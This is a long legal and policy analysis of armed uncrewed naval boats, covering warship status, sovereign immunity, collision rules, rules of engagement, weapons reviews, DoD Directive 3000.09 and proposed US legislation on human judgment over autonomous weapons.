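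Imura also relies on a rule that the later practice of a treaty's parties can show what its words mean. There is still little such practice. The United States is the most prominent supporter of remote crews, but it is not a party to the Convention, so its handbook is evidence of custom and not of what the parties have agreed. Australia classifies remote and autonomous craft as "naval vessels", a broader category than warships. The *Newport Manual* was written by respected experts, but they cannot make agreements on behalf of their governments.

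*From technology to law* takes the opposite view, that "manned by a crew" means people on board. It argues that the definition was meant to separate ships that express a state's sovereignty from private raiders, and that a disciplined crew aboard, serving in a clear hierarchy, distinguishes the two. On this view, a boat without a crew aboard may still be a vessel, but if it can deliver force it is legally a weapon, most like a naval mine or a torpedo.

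Requiring a crew aboard is the more natural reading of "manned", and the drafters can hardly have pictured a crew hundreds of miles away. But Article 29 does not contain the words "on board", and that reading leads to odd results. The article accepts that a boat would qualify if it carried only the sailors who worked its guns. A self-steering ship with three gunners aboard would then be a warship, while the same ship controlled by 30 sailors on a nearby destroyer would be a weapon. If the purpose is to keep violence at sea under state control, the 30 sailors serve it at least as well as the three gunners.

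The comparison with mines is useful whichever reading is right. Under a 1907 convention, a free-floating contact mine must become harmless within an hour after those who laid it lose control of it, and a torpedo must become harmless if it misses. The article proposes that states adopt a similar rule requiring armed uncrewed boats to neutralise themselves within an hour of losing their operator. That would be sensible for an explosive boat near a shipping lane. For a vessel meant to spend weeks at sea, "neutralise" should mean disarming the weapon rather than sinking the hull. Even then, an enemy could disarm a whole squadron by jamming its communications for an hour.

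### The argument that warship status was never required

Commanders Lena Whitehead and Aaron Waldo, two more US Navy lawyers, reject the premise of this debate, arguing in the Lieber Institute's *Vessels of War* (2024) that meeting the warship definition was never a separate legal condition for attacking an enemy. In their view, the law of war gives rights and duties to people, and a vessel is a tool people use. A state must ensure that lawful combatants, who have the right to fight and are accountable for how they do it, decide on and carry out any attack. They say the definition was a practical way to ensure this with the technology of the time, and its main purpose was to protect neutral merchants from abuse.

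Whitehead and Waldo give the example of a missile in a container on the deck of a naval supply ship with a civilian captain. Carrying the missile is transport, not an attack. If military officers elsewhere control the launch, and the ship is identifiable as working for its government, they think the state has met its obligations. The argument would suit the US Navy's new medium vessels well, since they are meant to carry weapons in containers and be commanded from a distance.

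It also contradicts other American lawyers, Parmley and Pedrozo, who write that only warships may exercise belligerent rights, the powers that the law of naval warfare gives a state at war. On their view, a boat must be launched from a warship or receive warship status before it fights. In the United States, the Chief of Naval Operations can grant that status. The Commander's Handbook partly supports both sides. It says that warships may exercise belligerent rights, but it also requires military personnel to direct the exercise of those rights "from any platform, manned or unmanned and however classified". The words "however classified" would be unnecessary if every such platform had to be a warship.

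Whitehead and Waldo are persuasive about attacks on enemy forces, since an enemy ship gains little protection from knowing whether a missile came from a commissioned vessel, but less persuasive about stopping neutral merchant ships. A merchant captain still needs assurance that a government sent the vessel ordering him to stop, and Whitehead and Waldo themselves say the legal definition of a warship developed largely to provide it.

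### Explosive boats

The *Newport Manual* does not count the explosive boats of the Black Sea as warships. It describes such uncrewed craft as remotely controlled, full of explosives and expendable, and classes them as weapons. *From technology to law* also considers them weapons, but objects that none of those features is among Article 29's criteria for a warship and that the manual does not say whether its conclusion depends on them. It warns that states could classify their boats at will if operational features could override the treaty's criteria.

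The objection is fair, because the features describe a mission more than a kind of boat. One Corsair rescued two airmen off Oman in June 2026, and others made one-way attacks on an Iranian base five weeks later. Under the manual's approach, the rescue boat could have been a ship and the attack boats weapons, although they were all the same model. A boat that fires missiles and returns for more is even harder to classify. Navies could at least record each boat's status in the mission plan before it leaves. They could still choose the label that suited them, but they could not change it after an incident.

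Whether Ukraine's attacks on Russian warships were lawful does not depend on whether its uncrewed boats are classed as ships or weapons. A state at war may use either against enemy warships, and the same targeting rules apply.

### Immunity and a stolen drone

A boat that is neither a warship nor a weapon can be an auxiliary, which is a vessel that a navy owns or exclusively controls and uses for non-commercial work such as carrying fuel. *From technology to law* treats warship and weapon as the only categories for an armed sea drone. This overstates the importance of warship status, because an auxiliary has several of the same rights as a warship.

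| | Warship | Auxiliary | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune from foreign seizure in peacetime | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| May pass through foreign territorial waters | Yes | Yes | Not in its own right |
| May attack in wartime | Yes | Disputed | Yes, as a tool of its state's forces |
| May stop and search neutral ships | Yes, though this is hardly practical with nobody aboard | Traditionally no | No |
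| Who may run it | A military crew, which can include civilians | Civilians, including contractors | Military personnel must direct attacks |

Sovereign immunity means another country may not arrest, search or inspect a vessel. It applies in peacetime and against neutral states, but does not stop an enemy from attacking or capturing the boat in war. The Commander's Handbook treats a vessel as immune if a state owns or operates it and it is in non-commercial government service. The Handbook claims immunity for all the US Navy's uncrewed systems, whether or not they are flagged as ships.

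In December 2016 the Chinese navy took a US underwater drone from the South China Sea as USNS Bowditch, an auxiliary survey ship, was about to recover it. The United States called the drone "a sovereign immune vessel of the United States" and demanded it back. China said it had picked up an unidentified object that might endanger shipping, and returned the drone within days. Fletcher and colleagues warn that a state that does not regard uncrewed craft as vessels can argue that the Convention does not protect them. Iran, which seized and released two American uncrewed boats in 2022, called its actions legal.

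This argument is legally weak, since government property is not free to take just because it is not a ship. The practical problem is more serious, because immunity gives the owner a strong complaint after a theft but does little to prevent one. Seizing a crewed warship would risk a battle, whereas a few sailors in a rubber boat can put a line on an uncrewed one without facing anybody.

A boat's status may also affect how its owner can respond to an attack on it. According to *From technology to law*, violence against a warship could amount to an armed attack, which allows self-defence, but violence against a weapon would not by itself. It might still be an unlawful use of force. Parmley and Pedrozo explain that the United States, in the Handbook, treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. It could therefore claim a right of self-defence whatever it called the boat, though other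 governments might not agree.

The watch team would help most by keeping a reliable record of where the boat was, because an owner misled by false satellite signals might base a protest on the wrong position.

### Passing through other countries' waters

A state's territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. Foreign ships may cross it under the right of innocent passage if they keep moving and do nothing to threaten the coastal state. Passage is not innocent if, for example, a ship practices with weapons, launches aircraft or military devices, or collects information that harms the coastal state's security. The Commander's Handbook holds that an uncrewed craft properly flagged as a ship has this right. Such a craft also has the right of transit passage through international straits such as Hormuz, which coastal states may not suspend in peacetime. A weapon has neither right,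 so its presence could violate the coastal state's sovereignty.

A USV with the right of innocent passage can easily lose it because of its sensors. It needs cameras and radar to avoid collisions, and may send what they record to an operations centre. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, notes that even unintended information-gathering by a civilian autonomous ship might make its passage non-innocent. A naval surveillance boat would arouse much more suspicion. Before it entered territorial waters, its operators could switch it to a passage setting that used the sensors for navigation but stored and sent only the data needed for safety, though the coastal state would have to trust that they had done so.

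A boat's behaviour after losing its link can affect whether its passage counts as innocent. Innocent passage has to be continuous and expeditious, and a ship may stop only as part of ordinary navigation, because of distress or events beyond its control, or to help others. A boat that loses its link and circles for an hour off a foreign naval base would be hard to defend as innocent, even if losing contact counts as distress. Continuing along the planned route is usually the better lost-link setting on such a passage. The coastal state can also order a warship that ignores its rules to leave at once, so the boat must relay radio calls to its watch team.

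### Stopping neutral ships

In wartime a warship may enforce a blockade. It may also stop a neutral merchant ship, inspect its papers and cargo, and divert or capture it if it is carrying forbidden goods to the enemy. An uncrewed boat could follow a freighter and order it by radio to stop, but it could not open a container or question the captain. *From technology to law* concludes that fully uncrewed boats are unlikely to be able to carry out such inspections even if they count as warships.

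A USV's legal status hardly matters when a destroyer is close enough to send a boarding party, because the destroyer's captain can exercise the right to board and use the USV as a lookout. Its status matters when no crewed warship is near and the USV alone tells a neutral merchant ship to change course. The merchant captain and his government could reasonably doubt whether an uncrewed boat had any right to give him orders. A navy that wants to enforce a blockade this way should publicly give the boats warship status beforehand and tell shipping companies how to verify an order.

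### Civilians and contractors at the controls

The rules on civilian operators depend on what the boat is doing. Civilians have long sailed US Navy supply ships, some as employees of private firms. The United States also claims immunity for privately owned, US-flagged ships that its military charters for a period, even when the owner's crew sails them. It was therefore not especially new for company staff to run Saildrone Voyagers for the 4th Fleet in 2023. For belligerent acts, though, the Handbook requires military commanders and personnel both to direct and to carry out the action.

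Civilian crews can complicate the legal status of the US Navy's larger prototypes. During their Pacific deployment in 2023, Ranger and Mariner carried civilian crews with orders to watch and to interfere only if absolutely necessary. Cheema and Sarandinaki cite reports of a large red button that stopped the ship and gave control to the captain aboard within seconds. They argue that a civilian master could make such a vessel an auxiliary, and that the button makes it harder to claim that a distant naval officer is fully in command. To use the ship in combat, the Navy would traditionally commission it and replace the master with a naval officer.

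Contractors in an operations centre are harder to classify. An engineer who repairs the control software before a patrol is doing ordinary support work, but one who steers an explosive boat into an enemy ship is carrying out an attack, which the Handbook reserves for military personnel. A technician who adjusts the target-recognition software during a mission falls between the two. Kraska reports that the *Newport Manual* allows auxiliaries to supply sensor or weather information for an attack as long as they take no part in commanding or controlling it. By that standard, the technician should let a sailor make any change that could affect which ship the boat hits.

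The contractor also takes a personal risk. McLaughlin (2025), in *Some current (and enduring) challenges*, explains that under the law of naval warfare, the treatment of people aboard a vessel depends first on the vessel's status. An enemy may attack an auxiliary on sight, and on the usual view the civilian crew do not count as collateral damage. If captured, they are prisoners of war. On land, a person's treatment depends on the individual. A civilian who takes part in fighting loses protection from attack while doing so, and the enemy may prosecute him for it.

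A contractor steering an armed boat from a building ashore does a sailor's work but is not on a vessel, so the land rule would presumably apply. He could therefore be worse off legally than a civilian seaman on a supply ship. Contractors who officially accompany armed forces can also be prisoners of war, but that status gives them no right to fight. Companies should tell their staff this before sending them to an operations centre in a war zone.

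### Who keeps the lookout?

Naval vessels with immunity must still follow the international collision regulations of 1972. The Commander's Handbook requires immune ships to follow them during innocent and transit passage, but does not consider those ships bound by the traffic lanes that coastal states set up for merchant shipping. The collision regulations define a vessel broadly enough to cover most uncrewed boats, including some that lawyers would call weapons in wartime. Cheema and Sarandinaki mention a fear that developers might design craft to avoid being vessels, and so avoid requirements such as navigation lights. Craft that did not meet these requirements would endanger other traffic in a busy strait.

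Rule 5 requires every vessel to "at all times maintain a proper look-out by sight and hearing", and by all other available means. It does not specify where the lookout must be. Fletcher and colleagues think it reasonable for a remote operator to keep the lookout using cameras, radar and microphones, but they expect courts to apply the same standard as on a bridge. Courts have held that relying too much on technology is not good seamanship. A boat with cameras but no microphone would struggle to meet the hearing requirement, particularly in fog, when ships sound their horns because they cannot see one another.

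An operator with ten boats cannot keep a continuous lookout on any of them, so most of the time only software monitors each boat's surroundings. A navy can argue that sensors and software together meet the lookout rule, and it would have a good case if they detect small craft more reliably than a tired sailor. But the rule requires a lookout "at all times", with no exception for an operator who is busy with another boat, so the number of boats per operator has legal as well as practical consequences.

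The regulations also require early and clear action to avoid a collision, and set out which kinds of vessel must give way. Having nobody aboard gives a boat no priority. A vessel that cannot manoeuvre because of an exceptional circumstance counts as "not under command". It shows two red lights at night, and other vessels must keep clear. A USV drifting with a dead engine would qualify, but losing its link would not be enough if the boat was still steering itself.

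Ships must help people in danger at sea, as far as they reasonably can. In a survey by an international association of maritime lawyers, the United States and 11 other countries said this duty still applies when nobody is aboard. A small boat may only be able to alert the coastguard and stay nearby with its lights on. But a Corsair has picked up two airmen, which makes it hard to maintain, as some states do, that an uncrewed vessel cannot assist. The watch officer should have standing permission to leave a patrol to help people in danger.

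### Who answers for a collision?

Suppose a petty officer is operating ten uncrewed patrol boats at 3 a.m. While he is freeing one from a net, another, which he is not watching, runs down a fishing boat. His mission commander assigned him all ten boats, a lieutenant commands the division, and a company wrote the software that failed to detect the fishing boat.

Cheema and Sarandinaki would regard the remote operator as the boat's master if she is responsible for it under a state's authority. The master of a fully autonomous vessel would be whoever the state appoints, and that person would answer for a grounding or collision as the captain of a crewed ship does. Somebody would therefore always be responsible, but that person may not be the one who could have prevented the accident. Imura considers it unsettled whether responsibility lies with the officer who sent the boat, the one who assigned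 it to that officer, or the one who brought the design into service.

In this case, if the operator followed his instructions, most of the responsibility should lie with whoever decided that one person could safely watch ten boats in a fishing ground. The Navy can make that clear beforehand by naming in its standing orders the officer who approves the number of boats per operator for each area. Otherwise an inquiry will tend to blame the petty officer, because his name is in the log.

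The fishing boat's owner could not have the USV arrested in port to secure compensation, as he could with a merchant ship, because it is immune. He could sue the US government under the Public Vessels Act, which makes the government liable for damage caused by its vessels, but a foreign owner can do so only if his own country allows similar claims by Americans. He would have to show fault, and most of the evidence would be on the Navy's computers.

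### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026. Friedman notes that it excludes warships, as does the safety treaty it supplements. Among cargo ships, it covers only those with a gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) of 500 or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. A 24-foot Corsair would be too small for the code to cover even in civilian hands. It is less clear whether the code would cover a large uncrewed supply ship that a navy ran as an auxiliary, because that ship would not be a warship.

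The code may still influence naval practice. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says that the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not aboard. As that arrangement becomes more familiar on cargo ships, a remote naval commander will seem less strange. The code does not settle the Article 29 dispute, though, because a merchant master does not need a crew under military discipline. Friedman finds an unresolved tension in the draft text, which defines autonomous ships as working without human assistance but then requires human oversight.

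PortNews' *IMO MASS Code takes effect*, summarising a law firm's analysis, reports that the code does not settle liability, since existing rules on collisions assume that a master and crew made the decisions. The firm advises owners to keep logs, sensor data and records of decisions.

A resolution drafted to accompany the code urges coastal states to admit autonomous ships if they are satisfied that the ships comply with it. A navy cannot rely on the resolution for a vessel the code does not cover, but it could choose to meet the code's standards on peacetime voyages and tell its hosts so. A harbourmaster deciding whether to admit an uncrewed ship could then judge it against those standards rather than rely only on the navy's assurances.

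## Who may authorise a robotic boat to use force?

The US Navy's legal handbook allows only military personnel to carry out attacks, but it does not specify which officer may give permission or how long before the shot they may give it. Both depend on orders that originate with the government and on whether the country is at war.

### From the president to the watch officer

In the United States, the president commands the armed forces but only Congress can declare war. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to tell Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days (90 at most) unless Congress approves. Uncrewed craft may weaken that limit. In autumn 2025 the Trump administration argued that its strikes on suspected drug-smuggling boats, most of them by drones, were not "hostilities" because the people on the boats could not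 endanger American personnel. A president with hundreds of armed uncrewed boats could make the same argument about a naval campaign.

Commanders turn the government's decision into rules of engagement, the orders that state when, against what and on whose authority a unit may use force. American units start from the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005 and are partly public. A combatant commander adds measures for a particular operation and asks the defence secretary to approve any that are beyond his own authority. The rules can be stricter than the law but never looser. They are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon, including armed USVs that the rules do not mention, unless a superior has restricted it.

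The rules for real operations are usually secret. In a war at sea, a navy might divide authority over an armed USV roughly like this:

| Decision | Likely holder | Can it pass to the USV's watch officer? |
|---|---|---|
| Declare another country's forces hostile | President or defence secretary, sometimes a combatant commander | No |
| Attack a target in port or ashore | Fleet or task force commander | Rarely |
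| Attack when civilian deaths are likely | A more senior commander as the expected number rises | No |
| Attack an identified enemy warship at sea | Task force or warfare commander | Yes, within limits of place and time |
| Defend the unit against an attack | The commander on the spot | Yes, though a superior may restrict how |
| Stop an attack | Anyone on the watch | Always |

If only the fleet commander may approve an attack, approval can come too late to be useful. A ship making 25 knots will move more than eight nautical miles during a request that takes 20 minutes. A junior officer with the same authority may not know that a neutral convoy is due in the same waters. The senior officer can avoid both problems by approving an attack in advance, with limits, and leaving a junior officer to confirm that the ship on the screen fits them. The junior officer needs a current picture of the situation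 and a working means of cancelling the attack, while the senior officer remains responsible for the limits.

### Self-defence in peacetime, attack in war

An American commander has both a right and a duty to defend the unit. In peacetime, the commander may use force without asking permission if the unit faces a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and under the standing rules "imminent" need not mean immediate. The response must be necessary and proportionate to the threat, and the commander should give a warning if there is time.

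In an armed conflict, once the government has declared an enemy's navy hostile, US forces may attack its warships because they belong to that navy. The commander does not have to wait for a threat, and may attack even a ship at anchor with most of its crew asleep. When a fast boat approaches a USV, the officer watching it therefore mainly has to establish whose boat it is, whereas in peacetime the officer has to judge what its crew intend.

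Governments and lawyers sometimes disagree about whether an armed conflict exists. In 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in one with drug cartels, and used that claim to justify killing the crews of suspected smuggling boats. Many legal scholars reject the claim. If they are right, those crews were criminal suspects, whom US forces could lawfully kill only to stop an imminent threat to life. A watch team whose uncrewed boat finds a suspected smuggling boat cannot settle that dispute, but the officer who reports the suspect boat's position should know whether the recipient plans to board it or destroy it.

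### May a boat with nobody aboard fire to protect itself?

The right of self-defence belongs to the state and its commanders, not to the boat, and they can defend equipment as well as people. The standing rules cover attacks on "US forces" and on property that commanders have designated for protection, and a Navy USV would very probably qualify. An American officer may therefore have legal authority to fire in defence of an uncrewed boat, but it is much harder to show that force is necessary and proportionate when only the boat is at risk.

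President Trump made a similar comparison in June 2019, after Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. He called off retaliatory strikes on Iran, saying that about 150 expected deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An officer defending a USV would also be weighing lives against a machine, although she would be trying to prevent its loss rather than retaliate for it.

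A navy that never defends its empty boats encourages others to seize them, as China did with an American underwater drone in 2016. The loss is worse if the boat carries missiles or the codes that control other boats. Before using lethal force, operators can sail the boat away, warn the attackers by loudspeaker, erase the codes and lock the weapon. If boarders are about to gain control of a working missile, lethal force may be necessary to protect the people it could later hit.

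Allied navies may have different rules on who can authorise force. British service personnel, for instance, rely largely on the ordinary criminal law of self-defence, which allows reasonable force to protect oneself or another person. That justification mostly disappears when nobody is aboard the boat, because a court would rarely find it reasonable to kill someone to protect property. A multinational task force should therefore check which country's law governs the officer at the console before giving that officer control of an armed boat.

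Whether anyone is aboard the target also matters. An officer can shoot at an incoming missile or an explosive drone boat without weighing a life against the vessel under attack, although she still has to consider what lies behind the target.

### What the people who plan an attack must check

The main rules on choosing targets are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The protocol's rules on attacks cover strikes from the sea against targets on land, and modern manuals of naval warfare apply similar rules to attacks on ships.

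Distinction means directing attacks only at military objectives. An enemy warship is always a military objective, and an enemy merchant ship becomes one if, for example, it carries troops or sails in a convoy under warship escort. A neutral merchant ship is normally protected, though it can lose that protection by resisting a lawful order to stop. The planner therefore has to establish both what a vessel is and what it is doing. A camera on a low boat may show a grey hull but not its flag, so the plan should state what other evidence the officer needs, such as radio emissions or a drone's view from above.

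Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. In self-defence, "proportionate" describes the response relative to the threat. The legal test for the officer's decision is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. Treaty law contains no formula for comparing a sunk corvette with dead passengers, which is one reason navies send harder cases to senior officers.

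Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is wrong or the harm would be excessive. This last duty is more demanding for an explosive boat than for a naval shell. Little can change in the minute or so that a shell is in the air, but a boat may take two hours to arrive, so its planners need a way to keep watching the target and to turn the boat round.

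The rules still apply after a boat hits a ship. Nobody may attack people who have surrendered or are in the water, and the parties must take all possible measures to search for survivors. If three more boats are following the first, the attack order should specify who decides whether the ship is still fighting and where the boats go if it is not.

### The legal review of the weapon

Before a navy can use a weapon, its lawyers must determine whether it has any lawful use. Article 36 of the same protocol requires this review for every new weapon, and Pentagon policy also requires one, but a review does not approve any particular attack. American reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can aim it at a specific military target.

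An explosive boat raises little difficulty on the first two points, but the third depends on how it is guided. If an operator steers it by camera, it can discriminate between targets only as well as the operator's picture allows. If software steers it towards the largest radar echo, it might be acceptable against a fleet alone in mid-ocean, but it would hit tankers in a busy strait. The reviewers should therefore specify the waters and traffic for which they approve the boat.

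The US Navy's plan to put weapons in interchangeable containers complicates legal review. Lawyers may have reviewed a missile years ago for use from a truck, and the USV may originally have been an unarmed sensor ship. The combination of hull, sensors, software and missile could still be new. A software update that changes how the system recognises ships could also make the combination new.

Reviewers may also have less time. A memo that Defence Secretary Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo does not cover USVs themselves, but it could cover an anti-drone gun that a USV carries. The ten days start when reviewers receive the required information, so a diligent lawyer can insist on proper test data first. In November, Vincent (2026)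 reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had reissued his guidance in corrected form.

### When a commander answers for an unlawful strike

A commander who orders an attack on civilians, knowing that they are civilians, commits a war crime. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be guilty because of subordinates' crimes. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, requires that the commander had effective control of the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

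The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to software because a program cannot commit a crime. If a boat mistakes a ferry for a warship and sinks it, there may be no subordinate whose crime the commander can answer for. A prosecutor would have to examine the commander's own decision. Sending the boat into a ferry route after reading that it could not tell ferries from warships might count as recklessness. International courts have sometimes accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

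Many wrongful strikes are mistakes and lead to no conviction. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Captain Will Rogers believed a fighter was attacking his ship. The ship's computers recorded the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending. The Navy prosecuted nobody, and the United States eventually agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. Rogers was trying to protect a crew of several hundred, so an officer who made the same mistake to protect an uncrewed boat would have a much weaker defence.

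Short of a criminal trial, a navy can relieve an officer of command or charge him with neglecting his duty. His country also remains responsible for an unlawful strike by its forces. Investigators would need to know what the officer had read about the boat's limits, which permission was in force and what the screen showed. The Navy should keep those records even when a strike doesn't look suspicious at the time.

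### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on weapons that choose their own targets, and replaced a 2012 version. It covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but excludes mines, unarmed vessels, and munitions that an operator guides by hand. The directive therefore doesn't apply to a medium USV with only radar in its containers, but does apply to the same ship when the Navy loads it with homing missiles. It may also exclude an explosive boat that someone steers by camera until impact, as in most Ukrainian raids.

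The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself once someone has activated it. If operators can monitor an autonomous weapon and stop it before it does unacceptable damage, it is "operator-supervised" but still autonomous.

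A particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts as a specific group, whereas a model or class of ship does not. A small change to an order can therefore change the category:

| Order to the boat | Category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sink the corvette that the operator has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Sink the four ships of the flotilla that the operator has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
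| Shoot down missiles aimed at the boat, with an operator able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, because of an exemption for defence |
| Sink any missile boat of a given class in an area, with an operator able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Sink any missile boat of that class, with no operator able to stop it | Autonomous | Yes |

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, supervised ones with a human on the loop and the rest with a human out of the loop. The terms correspond only loosely, because the software in a semi-autonomous weapon may track the target, decide when to fire and guide the weapon in, as long as an operator chose the target. An operator could mark a corvette at noon and a boat could strike it at two o'clock with nobody watching, and the weapon would still be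 semi-autonomous.

Directive 3000.09 requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon but need not control it manually, and that the appropriate level of judgment can differ between weapons and situations. A commander might meet the standard by sending a boat to attack any enemy warship in an otherwise empty stretch of sea for the next two hours, but the same order might not meet it in a fishing ground.

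Other requirements limit that commander. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request an operator's input before continuing. The services must test it against an enemy who tries to fool it, and must certify that its operators are trained. Its controls must show clearly what the operator must do and what the system will do. Combatant commanders may use the weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval.

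### Senior review and the exemption for uncrewed vessels

An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The officials first check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review, and later want evidence that the controls, training and safeguards work. A substantial change to the software, mission, target set or operating environment can require a new review.

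This review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships by engaging "materiel targets" (equipment) during sudden or massed attacks. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operational deployment. It is worded more broadly than the one for crewed ships because it is not limited to sudden or massed attacks.

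The exemption removes only the senior review and does not authorise any boat to fire. Testing, the legal review, the law of war, the human-judgment standard and the rules of engagement still apply.

The scope of "materiel" is also unclear. It plainly includes missiles but not boarding parties. A speedboat with five people in it is equipment, but destroying it would probably kill them. The equivalent rule on defence in the 2012 directive expressly excluded selecting humans as targets. The Navy should seek senior approval for any automatic mode that can fire on crewed boats, even if the exemption could be interpreted to cover it.

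The exemption also requires the weapon to be operator-supervised. An operator who has lost contact cannot stop an attack, so a weapon that keeps selecting targets after the link fails is not operator-supervised while the link is down, and the exemption should not cover that mode. To let a boat defend itself through an hour of jamming, the Navy would need the senior approvals. Otherwise, it could design the weapon to stop firing when supervision ends, which an enemy could exploit by jamming the link.

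The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need". The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver. The Pentagon must also report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

Pentagon projects may not comply with the directive. In October 2026 GAO reported on ten Pentagon weapons and tools that use AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials for four said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials for three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the ten were a small share of more than 300. But the directive's safeguards depend on those principles and on monitoring,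 and in February the office that helps units apply the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

### The overdue rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December no new version appeared to be public, and the 2023 text remained the published policy.

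The Pentagon could have finished a revision without publishing it. By law, it must tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, but it does not have to tell anyone else. In April 2026 the military approved a new edition of a related document, its joint targeting doctrine, without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the doctrine anticipates moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and that it says the pace of war may require fully autonomous systems.

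A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That describes current practice, which the department could change without violating Directive 3000.09.

Analysts want the rewrite to settle what a weapon system is. CSIS argues that the definition should include the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. This would change how USVs are reviewed. If a program ashore picks a ship and sends its position to a simple boat, a review of the boat alone would miss how the target was chosen. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions, which would spare the Navy from reclassifying every boat it has already bought.

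### What the Senate proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put the human-judgment standard into law. Its draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would bar the use of autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Weapons would have to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The Arms Control Association reports that the weapons would also need ways for operators to supervise and stop them, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The draft would also write the senior review into statute and create a central store of reports on failures and near misses.

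Much of this language came from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts came from one by Senator Mark Kelly. Under Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, the new phrase means that a commander or operator must be able to understand the situation in which the weapon is working, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. The bill would also let operators report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify any weapon that selects and attacks targets unsupervised, after a test under jamming and false signals.

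One of Kelly's requirements, fail-safes that enable manual control when a system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack", would be awkward for boats. A pilot in a cockpit can switch off the automation and steer manually, but jamming prevents a distant operator from taking over a USV. Kelly adds the qualifier "when appropriate given system design", which makes the requirement workable but also lets a manufacturer argue that its boat was never designed for supervision.

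The committee's version would therefore permit lethal autonomous weapons but make it harder for a defence secretary to remove their safeguards. The Arms Control Association notes that enforcement would depend heavily on the testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider similar issues.

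None of this had become law by mid-November, when the House and Senate were still negotiating over the act. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that both versions would expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress did not finish. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, one of the provisions' main authors, is in line to chair the Senate committee. He will probably be able to bring them back if they fail this year.

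### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's policy is worded more strictly than the American one. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The United States has made no such promise, and its policy does not rule out weapons that no one supervises after activation. But under British policy, human involvement can mean setting a weapon's limits beforehand without watching it in real time, so a British boat that attacked within those limits after losing its link would not automatically break the policy. In a joint operation, the two navies might therefore agree about most attacks but still need to compare the limits each requires.

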